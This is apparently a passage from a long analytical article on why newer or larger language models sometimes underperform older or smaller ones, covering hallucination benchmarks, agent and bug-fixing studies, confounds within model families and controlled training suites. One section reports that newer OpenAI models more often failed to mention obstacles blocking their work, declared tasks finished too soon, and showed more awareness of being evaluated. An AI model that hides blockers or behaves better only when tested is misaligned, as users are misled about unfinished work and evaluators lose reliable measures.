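Later models did better, though OpenAI also changed the tests. The hallucination section of the GPT-5 card has no PersonQA results. On SimpleQA without web access, OpenAI reported a hallucination rate of 40% for the reasoning version of GPT-5 and 46% for o3. It had reported 51% for o3 in the earlier card. OpenAI cautions that it tests the latest versions of models already in use, so its figures for them can vary slightly between reports. On prompts typical of real ChatGPT use, with browsing on, the share of factual claims that contained errors was 65% lower for GPT-5 than for o3.

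Incorrect claims rose from 1.1% for the reasoning version of GPT-5 to 1.5% for the newer GPT-5.1, then fell to 0.8% for GPT-5.2, according to Aigazine, a news site summarising OpenAI's card for GPT-5.2. The share of replies with at least one major error rose from 7.3% to 8.8%, then fell to 5.8%. By September 2026 OpenAI had changed its reporting again. The contents page of its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) lists a single hallucination test, based on cases that users had flagged, so nobody can extend the series that began with o1.

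An older model can also win on accuracy because it guesses more. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* compares o4-mini with its successor, gpt-5-thinking-mini, on SimpleQA:

| | Correct | Wrong | No answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

A leaderboard that counts only correct answers would put o4-mini two points ahead of the newer model. When the newer model does answer, it is right 46% of the time, almost twice as often as o4-mini. Any penalty above about 0.04 points per wrong answer would reverse the order.

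### Cases from 2026

Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *OCCUBENCH*, tested AI agents on 382 tasks from professional work, such as sorting emergency patients by urgency or processing customs declarations. The percentages completed by three generations of Anthropic's Claude models were:

| Tier | Version 4 | Version 4.5 | Version 4.6 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | 61.3 | 65.2 | 71.5 |
| Sonnet | 53.4 | 64.9 | 64.4 |

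Three of the four updates improved performance. The exception was Sonnet, which completed 248 tasks in version 4.5 and 246 in version 4.6. Each score has a standard error of about 2.4 points, so chance is enough to explain the difference, though Hu and colleagues suggest that the 4.6 generation may trade some depth of reasoning for efficiency.

The test set-up can easily change scores by more than that. A language model, Gemini 3 Flash, simulated the hospital and customs computer systems. With that simulator, the Chinese model Kimi K2.5 led another, GLM-5, by 1.5 points. When Hu and colleagues used Qwen 3.5 Plus as the simulator instead, Kimi trailed by almost 12 points. Sonnet 4.6 was also not level with its predecessor in every field. Its score was higher on education tasks (69%, up from 50%) and lower on industrial ones (64%, down from 71%), though each field has few tasks.

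A newer model may also solve more problems without producing better solutions. *Do Newer Models Produce Better Patches?* (Sun, Ståhl and colleagues, 2026) tested four models on 300 real faults in open-source Python projects. Claude Opus 4.6 fixed 133 and the older Sonnet 4 fixed 108. DeepSeek V3.2 also fixed 133, while the older DeepSeek R1 fixed 79. However, Sonnet 4 fixed 37 faults that Opus 4.6 didn't, and R1 fixed 23 that V3.2 didn't. Some of these fixes may be due to luck or to the spending limit of $0.50 per fault, which could affect models differently because their prices and the length of their reasoning differ.

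Sun and colleagues then compared the quality of the repairs, using only the faults that both models in a pair had fixed (71 for Claude and 56 for DeepSeek). One program looked for known types of flaw in the code, and another rated how easy the code would be to maintain. Neither found a significant difference between the older and newer models, but the test had little chance of finding one. On the check for flaws, the two Claude models had identical results for 66 of the 71 faults. Even if the other five had all favoured the same model, a result that one-sided would occur by chance about 6% of the time (2 × (1/2)^5), which is above the usual 5% threshold for significance.

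On the same 71 faults, Opus 4.6's repairs typically used about 2% more memory than Sonnet 4's. That difference is close to the normal variation between runs, so it hardly matters in practice. Across everything each model had fixed, Opus's repairs used less memory on average (215 MiB against 285), but this was because the two models had solved different mixes of faults. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of using a newer model, because Opus is a higher tier than Sonnet and the two DeepSeek models differ in design and reasoning settings.

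The most recent example comes from OpenAI's own tests. *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that both new models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most of OpenAI's alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer intends. They also took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks. In two tests, however, they failed more often than GPT-6 Astra to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. A user who doesn't hear about the missing file may think an unfinished job is finished. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) covers this under "Blocker Deception".

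Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, substantially reduce these omissions. The models can therefore report obstacles but do so less often by default, so the regression is mainly in behaviour. The newer models' capability rose. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, a test of multi-step professional tasks, at less than a third of the cost (Rojas, 2026, *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol AI models*).

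Some early users nevertheless complained of unproductive loops, confusing replies and tasks declared finished too soon, according to Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, but not everyone is sold*. OpenAI replied that some reviewers had missed last-minute improvements, but accepted that the experience could be better. Without counts or a side-by-side test against GPT-6 Astra, we can't tell from these complaints whether the new version was worse.

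Newer models may also recognise tests more readily. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the system card's finding that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated. If models behave better when they notice a test, their scores could improve between versions while their behaviour in ordinary use stayed the same or got worse.

### What changes along with the version

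A newer version differs from an older one in more than its date. Some of the other differences are within a user's control.

| What may change | Can a user hold it fixed? |
|---|---|
| Size | Not with closed models; with open-weight models, by choosing versions of equal size |
| Default reasoning effort | Usually, through a setting, though the same setting may produce different amounts of text |
| Refusal policy | No, but a tester can count refusals separately from errors |
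| Output style | Mostly, by specifying a format and cleaning up replies before scoring |
| Tool format | Yes, by using the same agent software, though it may suit one version better |
| Prompts tuned to the older model | Yes, but keeping them gives the older model an advantage |

Reasoning effort deserves the most attention because it can affect results more than a whole model generation does. In OccuBench, GPT-5.2 completed 54.7% of the tasks with no reasoning and 82.2% at its highest setting. If a new version had a lower default setting, users who didn't change it could get much worse results from a more capable model. Reasoning effort is harder to control in a chat app than through a developer interface. When OpenAI launched GPT-5, ChatGPT used a router, which OpenAI kept retraining, to choose between a fast model and a reasoning model for each request. Once users reached their limits,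 smaller models handled their requests.

A change in what a model refuses to answer can make it better for some purposes and worse for others. Between March and June 2023, the share of opinion-poll questions that GPT-4 answered fell from 97.6% to about 22%, and it often explained that it had no personal opinions. The share it answered of questions it was supposed to decline also fell, from 21% to 5%, or from 78% to 31% when a popular prompt was used to get round its safety training. The June version was therefore less useful to researchers simulating poll answers, but harder to misuse. With GPT-5, OpenAI shifted from training models to either comply fully or refuse to training them to give the most helpful answer its safety rules allow. Comparing the number of refusals before and after that shift would be a poor way to measure safety.

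Models and the software they run in also change together. OpenAI updated the Codex software alongside GPT-6 Astra, so the speed comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reflects both changes. Running the old and new models in the same software avoids this problem, but a model may do worse outside its developer's own software, as GPT-5.1 Codex Max did on PostTrainBench. The fairest check is to run each model in both sets of software.

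Reusing a prompt chosen for an older version can make an equally good newer version look worse. Suppose two versions each average 70% across possible prompts, with a standard deviation of about 4 points. A team tries ten prompts on the older version and keeps the best, which will score about 76% on average. If prompts that suit one version are no more likely than others to suit the next, the newer version will score about 70% with that prompt, and the team will see a drop of about six points. To avoid this, the team would have to try the same number of prompts on each version, then compare the versions, each with its best prompt, on questions it hadn't used to choose the prompts. A lead that holds across every prompt, like the older GPT-4.1-mini's BLEU lead over GPT-5 in the cataloguing study, can't come from this kind of selection.

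Users can sometimes delay a move to a worse version by staying with a dated snapshot of the older one. In 2023, OpenAI kept its snapshots available for only a few months, which Narayanan and Kapoor complained about. Anyone who has downloaded an open-weight model can keep it indefinitely. A model can also change while its name stays the same. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* compares the August and October 2025 versions of GPT-5 on six safety tests with images. One score didn't change, while three rose and two fell, each by less than one percentage point.

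Even when settings, software and prompts are controlled, versions of a closed model can differ in size and training. For example, newer models may have been trained more on material that resembles the test.

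## What a study of one vendor's models can and cannot show

Most of the reversals described so far come from comparing one developer's models, which limits the differences other than size. Models from different developers also differ in training text, filtering rules, post-training and how they split text into tokens, most of which are usually the same within one family. All of Google's Gemma 4 models, for example, use the same vocabulary of 262,000 tokens and have training data that ends in January 2025, according to the *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026).

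Alibaba's Qwen3 models allow about as clean a comparison of sizes as any released family. The *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025) describes eight models, from 0.6 billion to 235 billion parameters, all pretrained on the same 36 trillion tokens in the same three stages. Alibaba also published the base models' scores on 15 benchmarks, before any post-training. Six of the models are dense, which gives five pairs of neighbouring sizes. The larger model scored higher in 72 of the 75 comparisons between them.

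With the training text held constant, larger models outscored smaller ones almost everywhere, and chance could explain all three exceptions. On the science test GPQA, the 8-billion-parameter model beat the 14-billion one by 44.4% to 39.9%. That gap is nine questions out of 198, and its standard error is about 5 points if the errors are independent. In the other two exceptions, the 14-billion model led the 32-billion one by less than half a point.

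Even these base models differ in more than size. Alibaba chose the learning rate and the batch size (how much text the model processes between adjustments to its weights) separately for each one, which is sensible because settings that work well for a small model may work badly for a large one. People also rarely use base models; they use post-trained versions, whose training recipes differ much more. Saxena and colleagues wrote in *On the Limits of Scale* that comparing sizes within a family "reduces, but does not eliminate, confounds".

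### What changes with size inside a family

Developers' own reports show how much else changes from one model size to the next. The table uses the two reports above, the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) and Meta's *The Llama 4 herd* (2025). The token counts for Llama 4 come from Meta's model card, as quoted in Stanford CRFM's *Meta Transparency Report*.

| Model | Pretraining tokens | Distillation | Post-training | Architecture |
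|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 2 trillion | In pretraining and post-training | Shared recipe | Dense, text only, shorter context |
| Gemma 3 4B | 4 trillion | Same | Same | Dense, with image encoder |
| Gemma 3 12B | 12 trillion | Same | Same | Dense, with image encoder |
| Gemma 3 27B | 14 trillion | Same | Same | Dense, with image encoder |
| Gemma 4 E2B and E4B | Not published | Similar to Gemma 3 | Shared recipe | Dense, extra embeddings in every layer, image and audio encoders |
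| Gemma 4 12B | Not published | Similar to Gemma 3 | Shared recipe | Dense, takes in images and sound without encoders |
| Gemma 4 26B-A4B | Not published | Similar to Gemma 3 | Shared recipe | Mixture of experts, image encoder |
| Gemma 4 31B | Not published | Similar to Gemma 3 | Shared recipe | Dense, image encoder |
| Qwen3 0.6B to 14B | 36 trillion | From the 32B or 235B model | Distillation only | Dense, shorter context below 4B |
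| Qwen3 30B-A3B | 36 trillion | From the 32B or 235B model | Distillation only | Mixture of experts |
| Qwen3 32B | 36 trillion | A short first stage on another model's answers | Four stages | Dense |
| Qwen3 235B-A22B | 36 trillion | A short first stage on another model's answers | Four stages | Mixture of experts |
| Llama 4 Scout (109B) | About 40 trillion | Details not published | About half the fine-tuning data removed | 16 experts, 17B active |
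| Llama 4 Maverick (400B) | About 22 trillion | From the larger Behemoth, in pretraining | About half the fine-tuning data removed | 128 experts, 17B active |

In Gemma 3, the larger models were trained on more text, so comparing them by size overstates the effect of size. Under the scaling formula, with the constants that Besiroglu and colleagues estimated, moving from 4 billion parameters and 4 trillion tokens to 12 billion and 12 trillion lowers the predicted loss by 0.087, and the additional tokens account for about a fifth of that. This share is a rough estimate because the formula was not fitted to distilled models. In Llama 4, the same comparison understates the effect of size, because the smaller model, Scout, was trained on nearly twice as much text as the larger one, Maverick. The two also have the same number of active parameters, so Maverick is larger only in total parameters.

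Differences in architecture can make models harder to compare, as with Gemma 4. In Google's main table of text results, the 12-billion-parameter model outscored the 26-billion one on 3 of the 16 benchmarks that list scores for both. It also narrowly outscored the larger model on two separate tests with very long inputs. Its widest lead, 54.4% to 43.0%, was on a test of customer-service agents for a telecoms company. The 12-billion model is smaller in total but uses about three times as many parameters for each token (12 billion against 3.8 billion). It also has no image encoder, and Google included audio in its training data but not in the larger model's. Any of these differences could have affected the scores. The dense 31-billion model beat both on all five tests.

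Some recent families include small models that were cut down from a larger one. *Ministral 3* (2026) describes how Mistral made its 3-, 8- and 14-billion-parameter Ministral 3 models by repeatedly removing parts of a single 24-billion-parameter parent and retraining what was left by distillation. Comparing these models shows how much a network loses when it is cut down, which may differ from what a small network trained from scratch would lack.

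Nvidia started its two Nemotron 3.5 base models from different older models and trained them with different teachers. According to *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), both were distilled on 1 trillion tokens, Lightning from Super 3 and Super 3.5 from the higher-tier Ultra 3. They also used different formulas for measuring the gap between student and teacher. If Super 3.5 scores higher than Lightning on some task, its teacher may be part of the reason.

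Developers can also add models to a family months or years after its first release. *Apertus LLM Family Expansion via Distillation and Quantization* (2026) describes new Apertus models distilled on about 1.7 trillion tokens from the final phase of the original models' pretraining, when the data was filtered most strictly for quality. Whatever their size, the new models differ from the originals in release date, training data and training method.

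### How much a change of recipe can matter

Alibaba measured one of these differences by starting from a single saved copy of its 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model and continuing its training on mathematics and coding in two ways. One version was trained with reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for correct answers, and the other by distillation from a larger Qwen3 model. The table gives percentage scores on two years of AIME, an American school mathematics competition, and on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems.

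| Training of the same 8B model | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 55.0 | 42.8 | 42.0 |
| With reinforcement learning | 67.6 | 55.5 | 52.9 |
| With distillation | 74.4 | 65.5 | 60.3 |

Distillation beat reinforcement learning by 7 to 10 points, with about a tenth of the computation. The finished 14-billion-parameter model led the finished 8-billion-parameter model by only about 3 points on each year of AIME (79.3 to 76.0 and 70.4 to 67.3). Alibaba had distilled both models. If it had distilled only the smaller one and trained the larger one with reinforcement learning, the smaller model might well have scored higher in both years.

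Alibaba's finished 14-billion- and 32-billion-parameter models differ in training method as well as size. Alibaba distilled the smaller model and put the larger one through all four stages of post-training. With reasoning switched on, the larger model led on 19 of the 23 published benchmarks. The smaller one led on the other four, mostly tests of logic puzzles, tool use and following instructions. Those four leads were small (at most 1.9 points), and the scores can't show whether they came from size, training method or luck.

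Training a model for one purpose can also lower its scores on other tasks. The last two stages of post-training raised the 32-billion-parameter model's score on Alibaba's own test of tool use from 63.3% to 85.5%, but lowered its score on AIME 2024 from 83.8% to 81.4% and on LiveCodeBench from 68.4% to 65.7%. Alibaba suspects that training on a wider range of tasks weakened the model's specialised skills, and accepted the trade-off. If a developer made this trade-off for its large model but not its small one, the small model could outscore the large one in mathematics for reasons unrelated to parameter count.

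### Price and name as substitutes for size

Outsiders usually cannot even rank a vendor's closed models by size. Saxena and colleagues left closed models out for that reason. Others infer size from clues. Ekekezie (2026), for example, acknowledges in *Can LLMs in Draft-Verify-Revise Pipelines Resolve Deictic Ambiguity?* that the study labels one model from each of three vendors "smaller" and another "larger" based on price tiers and names.

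The task depends on what the word "previous" refers to. In one scenario, a doctor has already raised a patient's dose from 15 mg to 20 mg, and an AI assistant proposes 25 mg, with a return to the previous dose if the patient has side effects. The right fallback is 20 mg, but the patient's form lists 15 mg under "Previous Dose". A reviewer objects to the assistant's draft, and the model under test must decide whether the objection is right. The score is the average of the model's accuracy on correct objections and its accuracy on incorrect ones, so a model that always sides with the reviewer gets 0.5.

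For each vendor, Ekekezie ran two tests of whether the larger model did better, both of which accounted for the models' different reasoning-effort settings. In both tests, Google's Gemini 3 Pro beat Gemini 3 Flash, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 beat Claude Haiku 4.5. For OpenAI, neither test found a significant advantage for GPT-5.2 over GPT-5-mini. GPT-5.2's score ranged from 0.156 without reasoning, which was lower than GPT-5-mini's score at any setting, to 0.942 at its highest setting. A researcher would therefore have concluded that the bigger model is better at this task after testing only Google's models, but would have found no clear benefit after testing only OpenAI's.

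None of these pairs isolates the effect of size. GPT-5.2 and Opus 4.6 are newer than the small models they were compared with. Opus 4.6 also helped write the scenarios, which could have given it an advantage.

Prices can mislead in other ways too. Meta advertised Llama 4 Maverick as cheaper than its older Llama 3.3 70B, although Maverick has nearly six times as many total parameters. Maverick uses only 17 billion parameters for each token, so price may track active parameters more closely than total size. The cost of an answer also depends on how much the model writes. In Ekekezie's study, Gemini 3 Pro at its low reasoning setting scored higher than GPT-5.2 at its highest, at a cost of 0.3 cents per trial compared with about 5.6 cents.

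Even an open model's name can be misleading about its size. The "2B" in Gemma 4 E2B refers to 2.3 billion "effective" parameters out of about 5 billion, because Google doesn't count the extra embeddings in each layer. A study of closed products can show whether a more expensive tier does better on a task, but it can support a claim about size only if the models' sizes are known.

### Four scores and more than three explanations

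Suppose that the sizes are known and every score is exact. A study of one vendor can still leave the cause of a reversal open. In this invented example, a vendor has released a small and a large model in each of two generations, and a tester measures the percentage each gets right on one task:

| | Small | Large |
|---|---|---|
| Old generation | 60 | 66 |
| New generation | 74 | 71 |

In the old generation, the large model leads by 6 points. The small model improved by 14 points between generations. If those two effects simply added up, the new large model would score 60 + 6 + 14 = 80. It scores 71, so there are 9 missing points to explain. At least three explanations fit all four scores exactly:

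| Explanation | Effect of size | Effect of recency | Anything else | New small | New large |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Size now hurts | +6 in the old generation, −3 in the new | +14 for the small model | Nothing | 60 + 14 = 74 | 60 + 14 − 3 = 71 |
| Targeted training | +6 | +5 | +9 for the new small model, which the vendor trained for this task | 60 + 5 + 9 = 74 | 60 + 6 + 5 = 71 |
| Over-long answers | +6 | +14 | −9 for the new large model, which writes too much and makes mistakes | 60 + 14 = 74 | 60 + 6 + 14 − 9 = 71 |

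A mix of causes could also produce these scores. Recency might have added 10 points to both new models, while targeted training added 4 to the small one and long answers took 5 from the large one. The 6-point benefit of size in the old generation is itself only an assumption. Size might instead lower scores by 3 points in both generations, with recency adding 14 and special training for this task adding 9 to the old large model. The old small and large models would then score 60 and 60 − 3 + 9 = 66, and the new ones 60 + 14 = 74 and 60 − 3 + 14 = 71. The four scores therefore cannot show whether size helps or hurts.

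Each model's score can be written as the sum of a starting level, an effect of size if the model is large, an effect of recency if it is new, and an adjustment for anything peculiar to that model's training or behaviour. Four models then give four scores but seven unknowns: the starting level, two effects and four adjustments. Testing another small or large model from either generation adds one score but also one new adjustment, so there are still three more unknowns than scores. In statistical terms, the effect of size is not identified.

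Asking each model more questions would make the four scores more precise but would not help to choose between the explanations. With 400 questions per model, the 3-point gap between the new models has a standard error of about 3 points, so it could easily be chance. With 40,000, the standard error would fall to about 0.3 points and the reversal would be beyond reasonable doubt. But every explanation in the table predicts scores of exactly 74 and 71, so confirming those scores would support them all equally.

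To choose between them, a tester needs a measurement on which they disagree. Asking for shorter answers is one. If over-long answers cost the new large model 9 points, it should recover them and reach 80. Another is a task of the same difficulty that needs the same skill but looks nothing like what the vendor trained for. If targeted training explains the reversal, the new small model should lose its 9-point bonus there. The predictions for the two new models are:

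| Explanation | Short answers: small / large | Unfamiliar version of the task: small / large |
|---|---|---|
| Size now hurts | 74 / 71 | 74 / 71 |
| Targeted training | 74 / 71 | 65 / 71 |
| Over-long answers | 74 / 80 | 74 / 71 |

The request for short answers should go to all four models, with two controls that *Brevity Constraints Reverse Performance Hierarchies in Language Models* lacks. One is to use all the questions, and the other is to try a reworded prompt with no instruction about length. An unfamiliar task may be harder for small models in general, so the old pair has to take it too. Giving all the models the same training on the task before testing them is another way to remove a head start.

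The hardest explanation to confirm is that size itself now hurts performance. If it were true, neither test would show a change, but the same would hold for any cause the tester hadn't thought of, such as a mistake in training the new large model. Ruling those out would take new models that differ only in size, which an outsider can't get from a vendor's catalogue.

Which explanation is correct matters to the vendor as well as to researchers. If larger size now hurts performance on this task, the vendor should build smaller models for it. If targeted training explains the reversal, the vendor could give the large model the same training, which might raise its score to 80. If the large model writes too much, changing its instructions may be enough.

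### A real set of four scores

Qwen's results on GPQA resemble the invented example. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) compares Qwen3 with the later Qwen3-VL, which also reads images. Without extended reasoning, the scores were:

| | 4 billion | 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 | 41.7 | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-VL | 55.9 | 61.9 |

The smaller model led by 2.4 points in the older generation and trailed by 6 in the newer one. But with reasoning switched on, the older 8-billion-parameter model already led the older 4-billion one by about 6 points, so these results don't show that size started to help only in the newer generation. The smaller model's lead in the older generation may reflect how the models answer when they can't reason first, or it may be luck, since 2.4 points is well within the test's margin of error.

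The result also depends on which models the tester picks. Alibaba released a text-only update of the 4-billion-parameter model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, which scored 62.0. If the tester uses it instead of the 4-billion-parameter Qwen3-VL to represent the new generation, the larger model's 6-point advantage disappears. The update scored 20 points higher than the original at the same nominal size, so recency or training emphasis can matter far more here than doubling the number of parameters. These scores can't separate the effect of recency from that of training emphasis either.

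### Families are the sample

Even if a tester could work out exactly how size affects one vendor's models, it might affect another vendor's differently. *On the Limits of Scale* gives an idea of how much families can differ. The table shows how often a smaller model led a larger one by at least five questions, on two of its benchmarks and overall:

| | Qwen3-VL | InternVL3.5 | Gemma 3 | Molmo 2 |
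|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLINK (visual perception) | 37 of 210 (17.6%) | 48 of 392 (12.2%) | 2 of 42 (4.8%) | 8 of 14 (57.1%) |
| ScienceQA (school science) | 7 of 450 (1.6%) | 0 of 840 | 10 of 90 (11.1%) | 0 of 30 |
| All benchmarks | 3.7% | 3.3% | 3.9% | 9.0% |

A study of Gemma 3 alone would have found that larger models lose to smaller ones mainly on school science and rarely on visual perception. A study of InternVL3.5 alone would have found the opposite, with no reversals in 840 comparisons on school science. Some of the difference is chance, and the comparisons within a family are not independent. Gemma 3 has only three models, so one weak result for the largest can produce two reversals. On questions about particle motion and energy, for example, the 27-billion-parameter Gemma model scored 51.2% and the 12-billion-parameter one 95.1%. Molmo 2 has only two models, so its high reversal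 rate depends entirely on how those two compare.

A general claim such as "smaller models are better at this task" is about model families, including ones the tester has not tried, so its sample size is the number of families tested, not the number of questions. Similarly, a study of school size that tests 10,000 pupils in one town may describe that town's schools very well, but for a claim about schools in general it has a sample of one town.

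Suppose the true effect of size on some task varies between families with a standard deviation of 4 points. If a tester measures each family perfectly and averages the results, the standard error of the average is 4 divided by the square root of the number of families. The standard error is 4 points with one family, 2 with four and 1 with sixteen. An average effect of 3 points would be at least two standard errors from zero only with eight or more families.

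Real measurements also contain error from the questions. If two models disagree on 30% of 750 questions, the gap between their scores has a standard error of about 2 points. The two sources of error combine as √((4² + 2²)/F), where F is the number of families:

| Families | Questions for each family | Standard error of the average effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 750 | 4.5 points |
| 1 | 75,000 | 4.0 points |
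| 4 | 750 | 2.2 points |
| 16 | 750 | 1.1 points |

Testing one family on a hundred times as many questions barely reduces the error, while testing three more families halves it. The larger question set can even be misleading, because a tester who counts only questions would report a standard error of 0.2 points instead of 4.

Testing one family also can't reveal that results vary between families. A standard deviation measures how far results lie from their average, and a single result always equals its average. Someone who has tested only one vendor therefore can't calculate the 4 in the formula and has to borrow it from other studies or guess. Testing two families allows an estimate, but a very poor one.

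Ekekezie's main experiment had 12,600 trials, but they repeated 30 scenarios built from 10 basic examples. Ekekezie therefore treats the effective sample for a claim about new scenarios as 10 examples per condition. By the same reasoning, the effective sample for a claim about vendors in general would be three vendors.

Counting families can also exaggerate how much evidence there is, because developers build on one another's work. For example, DeepSeek has released models made by training Alibaba's Qwen models on DeepSeek R1's answers, so they are not independent of either family. If the effects of size in different families had a correlation of 0.25, sixteen perfectly measured families would give a standard error of about 2.2 points, compared with 1 point without the correlation, and adding more families could not bring it below 2.

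### What one family is enough for

A study of one model family can disprove a universal claim, such as that larger models are always better, because one well-measured exception is enough, whether or not it recurs in other families. On 71 ScienceQA questions about basic economic principles, the 4-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model was right on 31 that the 27-billion-parameter model got wrong, and the reverse happened on only 3. Luck alone would produce a result that one-sided about once in 2.6 million tries, so it is convincing even though it is one of the most extreme among more than 10,000 comparisons. The larger model had also trained on more than three times as many tokens, so the result counts against the claim that more training text is always better, but it does not show that having fewer parameters helped.

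A study of one family is also enough for someone choosing among its models. A company that wants to run a telecoms support agent on its own hardware might be choosing between two Gemma 4 models. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 11 points higher on the telecoms test and needs 24 GB of memory uncompressed, compared with 52 GB for the larger one. If the company's own trial calls give the same result, it can choose the smaller model without knowing why it did better. If its hardware also had room for the 31-billion-parameter model, which needs 64 GB and scored 69.3%, it would have reason to choose that one instead.

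The cause matters again when the buyer can do something about it. In the invented example, the new small model beats the large one 74 to 71. But if the large model's only problem is that it writes too much, asking it for shorter answers could raise its score to 80, so the buyer should try that before deciding.

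## Training experiments that change one factor at a time

Some researchers train their own models so they can change one factor at a time. In a controlled suite, they train models of several sizes on the same text in the same order and save copies of each model, called checkpoints, during training. They can then compare two sizes at the same checkpoint to see the effect of parameter count, or two checkpoints of one model to see the effect of more training text.

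The best-known suite is Pythia, which the research group EleutherAI released in 2023. It has ten models, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, all trained on the same 300 billion tokens of English documents. Each has 154 checkpoints. The models are much less capable than current ones, but researchers still use them because the data, weights and settings are public.

The original suite has only one model of each size, so luck could explain some of the differences between sizes. A number called the random seed determines a model's starting weights and the order of its training text. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained nine more copies at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, changing only the seed. Larger models consistently scored higher, except on hard tests where every size scored near chance. Only two of the 50 runs were clear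 outliers for their size, and both were 410-million-parameter models whose loss had spiked during training. Anyone who trained just one model of that size would have had a one-in-five chance of getting an outlier.

Individual answers varied much more than averages, as they did with Zhong and colleagues' copies of BERT. Two copies of the same size scored about 0.5 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. On a four-option test with evenly spread answers, they would choose the same option only about 62% of the time.

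Accuracy also fell late in training at every size except 410 million parameters, and it fell most in the smallest models. So an earlier checkpoint of a small model could beat a later one that differed only in the amount of training. Van der Wal and colleagues connect this decline with earlier research on "saturation", in which a small model's internal layers are too narrow for the range of words it has to predict.

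### Tasks that get worse with size or training

*Emergent Inabilities?* (Michaelov and Bergen, 2023) examined whether more training can also hurt large models. It tested eight Pythia models at eight checkpoints on ten of the Inverse Scaling Prize tasks and two versions of TruthfulQA. The 12-billion-parameter model got worse at eight of the 12 tasks during training.

For each task, they fitted this formula to the 64 scores, after putting all the variables on a common scale:

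accuracy = a + b × log(parameters) + c × log(tokens) + d × log(parameters) × log(tokens)

If b is negative, larger models do worse. If c is negative, more training lowers accuracy, and if d is also negative, the drop is steeper in larger models. The table shows each estimate divided by its standard error. Values above about 2 or below about -2 are conventionally significant.

| Task | Parameters (b) | Tokens (c) | Interaction (d) |
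|---|---|---|---|
| TruthfulQA, one correct answer | −10.90 | −11.45 | −2.97 |
| TruthfulQA, several correct answers | −24.72 | −23.89 | −12.02 |
| Memo Trap | −10.05 | −11.34 | −9.71 |
| Hindsight Neglect | −4.22 | −4.69 | −2.88 |
| Pattern Match Suppression | −3.20 | −9.58 | −6.37 |
| Resisting Correction | 5.13 | 5.63 | −1.89 |

On the first five tasks, larger models did worse and declined faster. Every model was trained on the same text, so differences in data cannot explain this, and the result is good evidence that adding parameters can lower a score. The figures overstate the certainty, because eight checkpoints from one run are not independent and there was only one run of each size. Michaelov and Bergen also chose tasks already known to produce inverse scaling, so their results do not show how common it is. They report that Anthropic's models, which McKenzie and colleagues had tested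 in a similar way, behaved much the same at comparable sizes.

Resisting Correction reports a decline in accuracy that such a formula can miss. Accuracy generally rose with model size and training, but the 12-billion-parameter model, which had been among the best at the task, got worse as training continued.

A controlled suite can also produce a reversal on ordinary mathematics. In *EvoLM*, Qi, Nie and colleagues (2025) trained over 100 models, mostly with 1 billion or 4 billion parameters. After general pretraining, the models in the table below went through the same three stages: further training on mathematical text, fine-tuning on solved problems, and reinforcement learning. The scores are percentages of correct answers.

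| General pretraining | Mathematics, 1B | Mathematics, 4B | Other reasoning, 1B | Other reasoning, 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 billion tokens | 18.0 | 15.7 | 27.5 | 28.2 |
| 160 billion tokens | 17.5 | 27.8 | 28.2 | 29.6 |

After pretraining on 80 billion tokens, the smaller model was better at mathematics than the 4-billion-parameter model. With twice as much text, the larger model led by 10 points. Qi and colleagues conclude that extra size improves results after post-training only if pretraining has been long enough. The scaling formula does not predict this reversal, because it gives the larger model a lower loss at both amounts of text. The table has only one model for each combination of size and amount of text, so the larger model's low score at 80 billion tokens could also be due to chance variation in training.

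Large models can also do worse than smaller ones when they are trained too long on too little data. In *Finding the Minimal Parameter Budget for Implicit Reasoning*, Wang, Tan and colleagues (2025) trained models of many sizes on about 310,000 facts from a public database, then tested them on facts they had not seen. With long training, accuracy rose with size up to a point and then fell. Larger models kept getting better at predicting the training facts, but they were overfitting, or memorising those facts at the expense of new ones. When Wang and colleagues compared each model's best checkpoint, larger models could match the best small one, so size lowered accuracy only when combined with too much repetition of the training data.

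### Mathematics scores that stayed below chance

In *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, Marín (2025) tested seven of Meta's OPT models, with up to 30 billion parameters, and five Pythia models on 250 mathematics questions from MMLU. Accuracy stayed at 19 to 20% at every size, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, while loss fell by 31%, from 3.1 to about 2.1. Marín writes that the agreement between the two separately trained families suggests a cause in the architecture they share, but elsewhere in the paper calls the question open.

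OPT and Pythia alone cannot show whether their architecture limits their scores, because they share more than an architecture. They date from 2022 and 2023, and Pythia was trained on 300 billion tokens, less than a hundredth of the 36 trillion that Alibaba used for Qwen3. Qwen3 is a better test because it has the same basic architecture but different training. Like OPT and Pythia, its models are decoder-only transformers, which predict each token from the ones before it. The finished 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scored 76% on AIME 2024, a much harder mathematics test, so the basic architecture does not impose a ceiling near 20%.

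The question format may have caused the flat scores. Gu, Tafjord and colleagues (2024), in *OLMES*, explain that small models without post-training often can't handle questions that ask for a letter from A to D. Such models need the cloze format, in which the tester compares the probabilities the model assigns to the full answers. *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025) scores most multiple-choice tests in both formats and keeps the better result. Magnusson, Tai and colleagues (2025), in *DataDecide*, used the cloze format and got meaningful MMLU scores from models with at most 1 billion parameters.

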